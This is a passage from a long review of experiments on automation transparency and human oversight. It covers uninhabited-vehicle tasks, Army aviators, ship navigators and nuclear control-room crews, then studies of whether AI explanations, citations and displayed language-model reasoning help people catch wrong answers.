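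Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues mainly studied letting operators choose how much to see, but they also compared fixed displays. In their first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised hits but also increased the bias towards agreeing, from −0.30 to −0.48, and did not improve sensitivity. These results weaken the case for transparency and are close to what would happen if the display simply made the advice look more convincing.

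The experimenters suspected that two features of the design might explain why the fuller display had not helped people use the automation more accurately. Participants had six seconds to look at the weights and conditions before the advice appeared, so the fuller display may have had less to add. The two displays were also mixed at random, so people couldn't settle into a routine for reading either one. The second experiment, with 88 students, removed both features. Participants decided faster with the fuller display, but they again did not use the automation more accurately, so the two features are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

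The same article also combines the group's vehicle experiments up to that point in one analysis, which indicates that higher transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, shortens decisions, lowers reported workload and increases trust. This combined result is more dependable than any single experiment, because small effects can easily appear in one sample and vanish in the next. It is weaker evidence about other settings, since the data come from one laboratory, one family of tasks and mostly students. Accuracy can also improve through hits alone, so the combined gain doesn't show that people catch more errors.

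### Why reviews disagree

Researchers outside Australia have used related tasks. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues, including three developers of the SAT model, published an experiment in which participants also managed several uninhabited vehicles with advice from a program. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list it among the studies in which higher transparency improved accuracy without slowing decisions or increasing workload.

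*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this experiment and several others for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Information about a program's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some experiments by Wright and colleagues, adding still more information made performance worse. Response time and workload did not seem to change.

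Studies found inconsistent effects from telling people how uncertain a program was. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing the program's reasoning raised trust and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. In the same experiment, information about reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. Bhaskara took these results as a sign that too much information may overwhelm operators, and concluded that researchers did not yet know how much information to show or what kind.

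Later reviews are more positive. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on how people comply with automated advice, reports that reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2020 and van de Merwe and colleagues in 2022 found that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. It also describes a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which covered both normal operation and automation failures and found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

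In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi argued that the existing narrative reviews had shortcomings. In one of her analyses, she combined the effects of transparency on task performance from ten studies, but these did not provide enough evidence to conclude that transparency improves performance on average in comparable studies.

These conclusions are less contradictory than they sound. A narrative review can report that most experiments point in one direction. Rajabiyazdi set a harder standard: enough evidence to predict an average benefit across similar studies, including ones nobody has run. Suppose ten studies show an average gain of 4 percentage points, with individual results ranging from a 10-point loss to a 20-point gain. Most reviewers would call this encouraging, but the studies disagree so much that a statistician could still not rule out a true average of zero.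 That would not show that transparency does nothing.

The reviews also differed in what they counted as transparency. Sargent, Walters and Wickens included displays of the raw data behind a recommendation, ratings of the program's confidence and instructions about how its algorithms work. In the vehicle task, confidence labels and a fuller display had quite different effects, so an average over both wouldn't describe the effect of either. The choice of comparison also matters, because adding reasons to a bare recommendation may help a great deal, while adding information about uncertainty to a display that already has reasons may do harm.

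The most useful finding for oversight may be that transparency increases operators' dependence on automation. This helps when the advice is better than the operator's own judgement, and most experiments score it as a benefit because the advice is usually right. But it is a risk when the operator's job is to notice wrong advice.

### What the vehicle task cannot show

Miller's argument is about whether an operator who understands the machine still has a lower workload than if she did the task herself. Most of the vehicle experiments instead compare a transparent aid with a less transparent one. The 2024 experiment allows a rough comparison with unaided work, because participants practised on 20 missions without the Recommender. In those missions, they chose correctly about 83 percent of the time, took about 14 seconds to make a correct decision and rated their workload at about 4.2.

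Their workload with the fuller display was also about 4.2, and with the plainer one it was slightly higher. On these figures, the Recommender saved participants a few seconds but no noticeable effort. The comparison isn't fair because the practice came first, when participants were slower but also fresher. Still, an experiment in which automation gives people little relief can't show whether transparency cancels out that relief.

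*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested 142 participants, who each did one block of missions with recommendations and another without. Separate groups had no extra display, a medium one or a full one in both blocks. Participants chose correctly 89 percent of the time with recommendations and 85 percent without them. They also decided about a second faster with recommendations, but did not report a lower workload.

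People with an extra display took 17.8 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 14.2 seconds for people without one. Most of the difference came from the medium display, which averaged 19.9 seconds, while the full display averaged 15.7. Average workload was 51.3 without a display, 59.3 with the medium one and 52.9 with the full one. A well-designed display thus added much less time and workload than a poor one, even though it contained more information, but these figures don't show that it made the task easier than having no display.

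An additional task probably explains some of the extra seconds that people with a display took. After each mission, they had to state whether the display's information was accurate, and they were right about 93 percent of the time. The group without a display did not have to make this judgement. The participants with a display were therefore doing something close to real oversight, since they had to examine the program's calculation as well as use its advice. In the 2024 experiment, nobody had to make such a judgement, and the fuller display saved time.

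This suggests a way to reconcile Miller's argument with the favourable results. A good display saves operators at least as much work as it adds when they can use its reasons as a quick aid to a decision, but it gives them more to check if they have to verify those reasons. An experiment could test this directly by using one display and varying only whether operators have to verify it.

The fuller display in the vehicle task also did some of the participants' calculations. They could read off the Recommender's results instead of finding each relevant condition on the map and adjusting the scores themselves. The benefit may come partly from this help with the calculations and only partly from understanding the program. Gegoff and colleagues tested this by showing the same graphs without any recommendation. The graphs did not make people's choices more accurate, which counts against the idea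 that they helped only by doing calculations. But people also had to judge whether the graphs were correct, so the experiment can't show how much effort the graphs would have saved someone who could rely on them.

The task also makes oversight easier because everything a participant needed to catch a mistake was on the same screen, and the map was always right. With a little more time, she could have done the whole calculation herself. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a doctor who can't read the language of the records, or about a controller that makes ten adjustments a second. They also don't cover a program whose display and advice both rely on the same faulty sensor.

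In most of these experiments, judging advice was the only task. Graded alarms, which separate a probable problem from a possible one, helped people in earlier experiments that included a second task. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that busy people may rely more on such cues because they have less time to verify advice. Single-task experiments could therefore underestimate the benefits of some kinds of transparency. They could also underestimate its drawbacks, because spending five more seconds on a graph takes no time away from other work, such as answering a radio call.

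The participants were mostly students of about 20 with less than an hour's experience of the task, and they found out after every mission whether they had been right. Nothing happened until they answered the Recommender. A navigator supervising an automatic turn has years of experience, but the ship is already moving while she reads, and she may never learn which of her judgements were wrong.

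## Simulator studies with professional operators

Few researchers have tested transparency on people who supervise machines for a living. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 transparency experiments in safety-critical fields, published between 2000 and the start of 2021. Only four used people classed as experts. Two of these tested car drivers, and the other two tested airline pilots and nuclear plant operators.

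The main studies of professionals seem to contradict one another. A US Army laboratory advises designers to hide most information about the automation from busy pilots. Researchers in Norway found that transparent displays helped ship navigators understand an automatic system without adding to their workload. In a nuclear control-room simulator, transparency helped crews with one kind of automation but not with another.

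### A workload panel for Army aviators

In the Army simulation with the lights, radio, joystick and fuel tanks, Vogl and colleagues varied how much information the software displayed about itself and whether it needed the aviator's consent to take over a task. The 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, each completed a ten-minute session with every combination.

With the opaque display, the aviators saw only the four switches for handing over jobs. The transparent display added a panel with the software's estimate of their workload over the past ten seconds, its forecast for the next five, and the thresholds at which it would start or end a handover. They could also use the panel to change, within limits, how the software made these decisions. The panel therefore showed why the software would take over the joystick, but not how well the computer was steering or whether it had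 tuned the right radio channel.

Vogl and colleagues expected the panel to lower workload and improve situation awareness, but they concluded that it did the opposite. They combined ten measures of workload and found a difference between the displays (p = .002, η² = .35), which they interpreted as higher workload with the transparent one. They also found a difference across ten combined measures of situation awareness (p = .005, η² = .29) and concluded that aviators understood and predicted more with the opaque display. They thought the panel was one more thing to scan in a task that already demanded a lot of attention. They advise designers to use opaque displays by default, let pilots approve handovers, and keep transparency for training, rehearsal, quieter phases of flight or moments when the pilot asks for it.

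However, a test on combined measures shows only that the displays differed. We need the individual measures to find out which display was harder to use. The table gives their averages across both kinds of handover.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | p < .001 |
| Score on the lights task, out of 100 | 65.2 | 67.5 | p = .001 |
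| Workload on the NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | Not significant |
| Workload rated during the task, from 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 | Not significant |
| Comprehension questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | p = .006 |
| Projection questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | p < .001 |

Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly, and on these averages the aviators did better on both with the transparent display. Yet Vogl and colleagues write that transparency made multitasking and monitoring worse. Most likely, they misread the signs. Before the analysis, they put a minus sign in front of every performance score so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Anyone who forgets this step will read −0.63 as a better score than −0.80. The table above restores the original signs.

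The conclusion about projection has a similar problem. Aviators scored more than twice as high on the projection questions with the transparent display, but the report's summary attributes the higher scores to the opaque one. The closing section contradicts the summary and lists support for projection as an effect of transparency. It isn't clear why the panel helped so much, since the only projection question quoted in the report is about how many seconds remain until the next workload prompt.

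The opaque display produced better comprehension, but mainly when the software took over tasks without the pilots' approval. In those sessions, the average comprehension score was 0.70 with the opaque display and 0.57 with the transparent one. When pilots approved the handovers, the scores were 0.85 and 0.82, respectively.

The published averages may be wrong, in which case the conclusions could still be right. But until Vogl and colleagues explain the discrepancy, their study is poor evidence that transparency raises workload. The aviators' own ratings hardly changed, whether they rose or fell.

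The eye-tracking results are better evidence for the drawback Miller described. With the panel on the screen, aviators looked back less often at the drifting circle and the fuel tanks, so the panel probably took some of their visual attention. Their scores on those two tasks did not change significantly.

The consent rule had clearer effects. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when aviators approved handovers and 0.64 when the software imposed them. Part of this gap may be trivial, because one question asked which jobs the computer had done, and people tend to remember a switch they flipped themselves. But the aviators also scored about 69 on the radio task with a choice and 44 without one. When the software imposed handovers, they spent about twice as large a share of their looking time on the fuel display while the computer was managing it, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of distrust.

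### An experiment without a breakdown

The automation in the Army study never broke down. In this simulation, "reliability" means the computer's target score, not its chance of failure. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) explain in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that in an earlier version of the software, the computer always pressed the right button in response to the lights. A lower reliability setting only made it wait longer. With a five-second limit and a setting of 80, it pressed the button after one second.

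For the aviator study, the researchers added more realistic mistakes but kept the computer to the same target scores in every session. They did not measure whether aviators caught its mistakes, and the panel would have been little help in catching them because it showed only the reasons for handovers.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for the advice to hide information. Suppose that a display costs the operator an amount of effort K in every session and saves an amount B in a session where the automation fails. If failures occur in a share p of sessions, the display's average value is

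pB − K

If an experiment includes no failures, p is zero and the display can only look like a burden, however large B is. It can measure K, but whether designers should hide the information also depends on p and B.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish displays that let an operator see into the automation from automation that runs invisibly in the background, which some engineers also call "transparent". Invisible automation can free up an operator's capacity, and they consider it an option where the automation is fail-safe. They also describe a case where B was very large. Boeing's developers chose invisible automation for MCAS, a function on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Pilots knew little about MCAS,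 which did them no harm on nearly all flights, but two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after it acted on faulty sensor readings.

### Navigators reading a collision-avoidance system

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. They created 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four versions of the display that differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. In the earlier ferry example, the decision would be to give way, the planned action would be the turn, and the input data might include the ferry's speed and distance.

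Navigators had better situation awareness with more transparent displays, and their workload did not increase. But when the display showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it was going to do.

Heavier traffic reduced situation awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension, whatever the display. The one exception was that, with enough transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. This is useful for oversight because navigators most need to judge the system's reasoning when traffic is complex. The result doesn't show that they can do so in time, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about applying these results to time-critical work.

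Reading time can increase without raising workload ratings because the ratings mostly reflect how hard the work feels. An operator can read at a comfortable pace for 25 seconds instead of 20 and feel no extra strain. The added time matters when she has other work to do. If she supervised 12 ships from a control room on shore, for example, five more seconds per ship would add a minute to every round of checks, and she might feel that as workload.

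The students who chose between uninhabited vehicles usually decided faster when they saw the program's reasoning, whereas the navigators became slower. The students were timed while choosing a vehicle, a task in which the program's calculation could replace part of their own. The navigators were timed on understanding a decision the system had already made, so the reasoning gave them more to take in. This difference could explain the opposite results, but nobody has tested it.

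According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers fitted the display to its users by observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they use to avoid collisions, then developing the display in workshops with five navigators. A display may take less effort to read if it presents information in the order navigators already think about it. The experiment measured how well and how fast navigators understood the system. They need that understanding to catch a bad manoeuvre, but the experiment doesn't show how many they would catch.

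### Nuclear crews and two kinds of automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole nuclear plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation of single components. A nuclear plant has a great deal of it, including controllers that hold a level or pressure steady and interlocks that block an action until it is safe. If an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens, the pump may be broken, or an interlock may be blocking it because a valve is closed. If the control-room screens don't show the interlock, she has to work out which it is from other readings.

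In the more transparent versions, the screens showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and crews could follow controllers and automatic programs in detail on additional displays. Crews also received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

In the third experiment, an automatic agent carried out the procedures for starting up a cold reactor. The crew monitored the agent and had to step in when it was interrupted. Without transparency, they had to infer its actions from the state of the plant. With transparency, they had two more displays, which showed the current step, the actions to come, any alerts and a history of the agent's actions.

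The table gives the effects of higher transparency, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir report them in their review.

| Measure | Automation of single components | Agent running procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, as operators rated it | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first experiment, better with some messages in the second | No difference |
| Response to disturbances in the plant | Faster | No clear benefit |
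| Noticing abnormal readings and alarms | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the goals of the scenario | Better | No difference |

The results for single components are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Miller's argument. When professionals running a complex plant received more information about the automation, they reported less workload and responded faster. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that transparency compensates for the harm done by hidden automation. In the pump example, a symbol for the interlock would save the operator a search.

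In the second experiment, some crews heard only what equipment had failed, while others also heard why. Only the crews that heard the reasons reported better situation awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that such self-ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness, but this problem doesn't affect the finding that crews noticed more abnormal readings.

Crews who had the agent's displays noticed fewer abnormal readings and checked system information less often than crews without them. In the nuclear simulator, fewer checks went together with missed problems, whereas students who used the calculator less did no worse. The operators may have been watching the agent's account of its progress when they should have been watching the reactor, but the results can't confirm this.

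Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle from components to agents. The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because the third experiment differed from the others in several ways. The automation did more of the work, the crew mostly monitored it, and the new information was on separate screens instead of next to the components. Any of these differences could have removed the benefit.

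### Why the studies disagree

If the Army averages are correct, the studies disagree much less about workload, because the aviators, like the navigators and the crews supervising the agent, reported similar workload with both displays. The studies still differ on who benefited and how, and they were so unlike one another that several explanations are possible.

| Study | The operators' work | Time pressure | What transparency added | Problems that arose |
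|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army aviators | Four tasks at once, with some handed to a computer | High throughout | Estimated workload and the rules for handovers | Routine mistakes at a constant rate |
| Ship navigators | Interpreting one system's display | Not time-critical | Decisions, plans, reasoning and input data | Complex traffic |
| Nuclear crews, single components | Running the plant | Highest during disturbances | Automatic activity, mostly beside the component | Equipment failures and disturbances |
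| Nuclear crews, procedure agent | Monitoring the agent and stepping in | Highest during disturbances | The agent's steps, plans and history on separate screens | Interruptions and disturbances |

Competing tasks are the most obvious explanation, which fits the aviators' eye movements but not the nuclear results. Transparency helped the crews who were running the plant but not those who mostly watched. Crews share their work, however, so someone in a busy control room may still be free to read a screen. Transparency also did not raise workload in the student experiment that added a second task. No experiment has given professionals the same transparent display with one task and then with several, so the effect of competing tasks on them is still a conjecture.

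There is more support for an effect of time. The navigators' experiment directly showed that people take longer to understand a system when they also see its reasoning. Among students, transparency did not make up for a short deadline, but no one has yet measured how the extra reading time affects professionals with a deadline. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of people making decisions in a changing situation, found that transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance. It suggests that transparency may be less useful when a situation keeps changing and demands a lot of attention, but this is one possible interpretation of a single result, and the study did not include a static version of the task for comparison.

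Where the information appears may also matter. Operators could see component automation where they were already looking, whereas the agent's displays and the Army panel gave them additional places to look. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise designers to consider building such information into existing displays. The advice is sensible, but these studies didn't isolate the effect of placement, because the nuclear experiments changed the automation and the placement together and the Army study showed the information only on its panel.

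The displays also differed in content, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. The Army panel explained when the computer would take a job, the navigators' display explained a manoeuvre, and the component displays showed what a machine was doing at that moment. Skraaning and colleagues found such differences even among experiments based on the SAT model, where designers put similar information at different levels and repeated some of it across levels. A claim that "Level 2 transparency" helps may therefore refer to different displays in different laboratories.

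The participants' expertise is hard to compare across studies because some tasks were closer to their work than others. The aviators were experienced pilots, but the Army simulation uses simplified tasks that non-pilots can easily learn, and participants had to score only 60 percent on each task before the experiment began. The navigators interpreted traffic like that they meet at work, and the nuclear operators used a simulator of a whole plant. Someone with years at sea may recognise a right-of-way problem almost immediately, but an aviator has no such experience with a graph of her own estimated workload. None of the studies compared experts with novices on the same display. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* adds that it is difficult to vary transparency cleanly in realistic simulators, so greater realism can make the cause of a result less certain.

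The most important gap for oversight is how operators respond when the automation itself fails. The nuclear crews had to respond to faulty equipment and disturbances, which came closer to an emergency than anything in the other two studies. But a broken pump is different from automation that does the wrong thing without signalling any uncertainty, such as an agent that skips a step or a ship that turns towards shallow water. One experiment could address several of these questions by giving aviators one task in some sessions and four in others, with and without a display of how the computer is doing its job. In a few sessions, the computer would make a serious mistake without warning. If aviators with the display caught the mistake sooner, researchers could compare that benefit with the attention the display took in all the other sessions.

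## Experiments on explanations from AI systems

Unlike the simulator studies, experiments on AI explanations usually include cases where the machine is wrong and nothing warns the operator. Researchers mix wrong answers with right ones, vary the accompanying explanations, and count how many wrong answers people accept. If an explanation reduces the work of checking, people should catch more wrong answers, or catch as many in less time. If it only adds reading, they should slow down, or ignore it and accept the answer anyway.

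### Explanations that let people check the answer

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system whether her client can end a contract early, and it answers yes. The system could point to clause 14, which she can read to check the answer. It could also report that it gave most weight to the words "notice" and "termination". That may accurately describe how the system reached its answer, but she would still have to read the contract to find out whether the answer is right.

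*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely help people and AI systems do better together than either does alone, because explanations seldom let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. A path drawn through a maze is easy to verify, because anyone can follow it to the exit. But if the path runs through a wall, the reader learns only that this path fails, since another path might still reach the same exit. For a maze with three exits, they predict that a path to the recommended exit would help little, while the shortest paths to all three would help a good deal, because the reader could compare them.

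A citation has the same weakness as the single path. Clause 14 may support the system's answer, but the lawyer can't tell from that clause alone whether clause 31 makes an exception.

### The cost-benefit account

Two earlier experiments, which used simulated AI systems instead of language models (the programs behind chatbots), shaped much of the later work. The more recent is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Previous studies had found that people accepted about as many wrong AI answers with explanations as without them, and some researchers blamed this on fixed biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right, and so engage with an explanation when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task alone.

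An example with invented numbers shows how this works. An AI system is wrong one time in five, and a person would give 300 seconds of effort to avoid a wrong answer. Checking an answer is therefore worth up to 60 seconds of her effort. She can solve a small maze herself in 10 seconds, so she checks the answer with or without an explanation. A large maze takes her 180 seconds, so without an explanation she accepts the answer unchecked. With an explanation, she checks the answer if the system draws its path and she can follow it in 15 seconds, but not if it lists the turns in words and following them takes 90 seconds.

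Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick the real exit of each maze from four options, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path always crossed a wall.

The first study compared the AI's suggestion alone with the suggestion plus a highlighted path, in mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. As predicted, the path made no difference to over-reliance in the small mazes and reduced it in the large ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one. In the second study, people who read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted.

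The third study made the AI's mistakes easier to see. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people used this version. In the fourth study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits with the AI's suggestion alone, or fewer credits if they also received an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

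The results are good evidence that over-reliance responds to effort and reward. The account is less useful for predicting what will happen in a new task because, as the medium mazes showed, nobody can say in advance how hard a task must be before an explanation helps. The explanations were also unusually good, since every mistake visibly crossed a wall. A system that could reliably colour its own illegal moves blue could avoid making them, much as Bainbridge's computer could sound an alarm instead of showing the operator the correct range.

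The account implies, as Moray and Inagaki argued, that it can be sensible not to check a reliable system. If the AI in the example were wrong only once in a hundred answers, a person who accepted its answers without checking would lose an average of 3 seconds per answer, less than the time needed to follow even the highlighted path.

### Making people think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the other early experiment, tested ways to make people think about the answer before they relied on the machine. The task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to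 decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The analysis covered 199 people.

The table shows how often people found the right ingredient, and how often they accepted the AI's suggestion, on the questions the AI got wrong. People without an AI answered the same questions.

| Arrangement | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable |
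| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Advice and explanation after forced reflection | 27% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than they would have without it. Across all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong, forced reflection made no significant difference to performance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it works by increasing the effort needed to rely on the advice. It does not make the advice easier to check, so better oversight takes more of the operator's time.

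People rated the system as more complex when they had to think first (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder. Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, though the differences were significant only among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

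Buçinca and colleagues also warn that these same people gained most. On questions where the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the other half it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, rising from 8 to 29 percent in the first group and from 9 to 26 percent in the second. An unequal benefit is therefore plausible, but it depends on the measure.

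### Sources and explanations for language models' answers

Language models change the problem because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of how this affects checking. In the experiment, 162 members of the public checked 15 facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group checked them against the whole article, another against the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third against a language model's explanation.

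| Material for checking | Time for a correct judgement | Workload, from 0 to 20 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 11.6 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 9.7 | 84% | 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 9.5 | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates by assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong. Irons and colleagues directly confirm the main pattern that people with the explanation were much worse at spotting wrong answers than people with the whole article.

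The problem is barely visible in overall accuracy, which was 86 percent with the article, 83 percent with the paragraphs and 81 percent with the explanation. These differences were not significant. In every hundred answers, people with the explanation accepted about 12 more wrong ones than people with the paragraphs, but rejected about 10 fewer right ones. The explanation saved less than 8 seconds per answer compared with the paragraphs, and workload was practically the same.

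The paragraphs therefore reduced the work of checking without an obvious loss of oversight, as a good explanation should. They worked less well for answers that combined facts from several parts of an article. People given the whole article did somewhat better on these answers than people given the paragraphs, but the difference was not significant. People given the language model's explanation did significantly worse on these answers than those given the whole article.

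The researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, including wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model's explanations sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped more. But many products generate explanations to support an answer they have already given, so the warning applies to them.

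Other experiments also support offering sources, with caveats. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had each participant answer eight questions with a language model's help. They separately varied whether the model was right, gave an explanation and offered clickable sources. According to a later paper by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

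A citation makes an answer easier to check only for someone who opens it. Everyone else sees a sign that the answer has support, whether or not it does. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, refers to evidence that citations can raise trust even when the support is weak.

*HoT* (2025) tested a method in which the language model highlights the facts from the question that its answer uses. People took an average of 47 seconds to judge an answer with highlights, nearly 25 percent less than without them. The paper warns that a highlight, like a citation, can draw the reader's eye to a fact that does not support the answer.

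A more thorough display of evidence can take so much effort to use that it doesn't change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches the claims in a language model's answer with evidence from research papers. In a writing task with 26 people, the interface lowered their trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. One suggested reason is that learning the interface took attention away from the writing, which is Miller's objection in a new setting. Participants had little time left to act on their doubts about the answers.

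### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some products show the user this text or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people judge answers they can't work out themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

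| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer, improves their judgement. But by their own figures, the full reasoning improved judgement too. People who read it accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and the same share of wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, comes to about 0.6 with the full reasoning, 0.5 with the two-sided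 explanation and 0.2 with the answer alone. The two-sided explanation differs from the full reasoning mainly in making people more cautious.

The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But with 25 people in each group, every percentage for wrong answers is based on about a hundred judgements, so a gap of 4 or even 7 points could easily be chance. All five groups clearly did badly, and none of the explanations made up for the participants' lack of skill. Even the most cautious group accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

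Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time and the full reasoning 57 percent. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning that something was wrong, or wrong answers may simply have come with more confusing reasoning.

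Palod and colleagues asked about confidence, trust and helpfulness, but not about workload. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found full reasoning from the same model the hardest kind of explanation to understand, and rated it highest in mental demand, effort and frustration. Summaries were easier. Together, the two studies suggest that a summary saves effort but may also remove details that help a reader recognise a right answer. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different participants and tasks.

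The layout of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for mistakes in GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual questions. The solutions averaged about four steps. The researchers planted one mistake in some of them and presented the reasoning in six formats.

People located the faulty step 95 percent of the time when the model wrote plain step-by-step text, and 90 percent of the time when it split the problem into smaller questions. This fell to 57 percent when it wrote a plan and then carried it out, and 52 percent when it adapted a general template. Yet the plan was the most popular format overall, with 26 percent of the votes compared with 22 percent for the plain text. A plan may look well organised while giving the reader two accounts of the solution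 to compare.

Lim and colleagues also report more false alarms with the popular formats. People wrongly reported a mistake in 8 percent of the sound solutions in plain text, 19 percent of those with a plan and 21 percent of those with smaller questions. Each person checked only one solution in each format, so these differences amount to about three judgements. The gap in locating mistakes is more convincing because it is much larger.

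If a long explanation takes too much effort to read, the designer can make it easier to search. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary reasoning text with interactive versions with features such as a problem summary and controls for stepping through the solution. People found more mistakes with the interactive versions. The fastest version, which presented the reasoning as a graph, took them an average of 57.9 seconds per question, compared with 64.7 for the text. The time saved is small compared with the variation between people, but the result shows that better checking doesn't have to take longer.

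### Expressing uncertainty

A system can also save its users work by showing them which answers need checking. The evidence that people use such signals well is mixed. In the experiment with pictures of meals, participants who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

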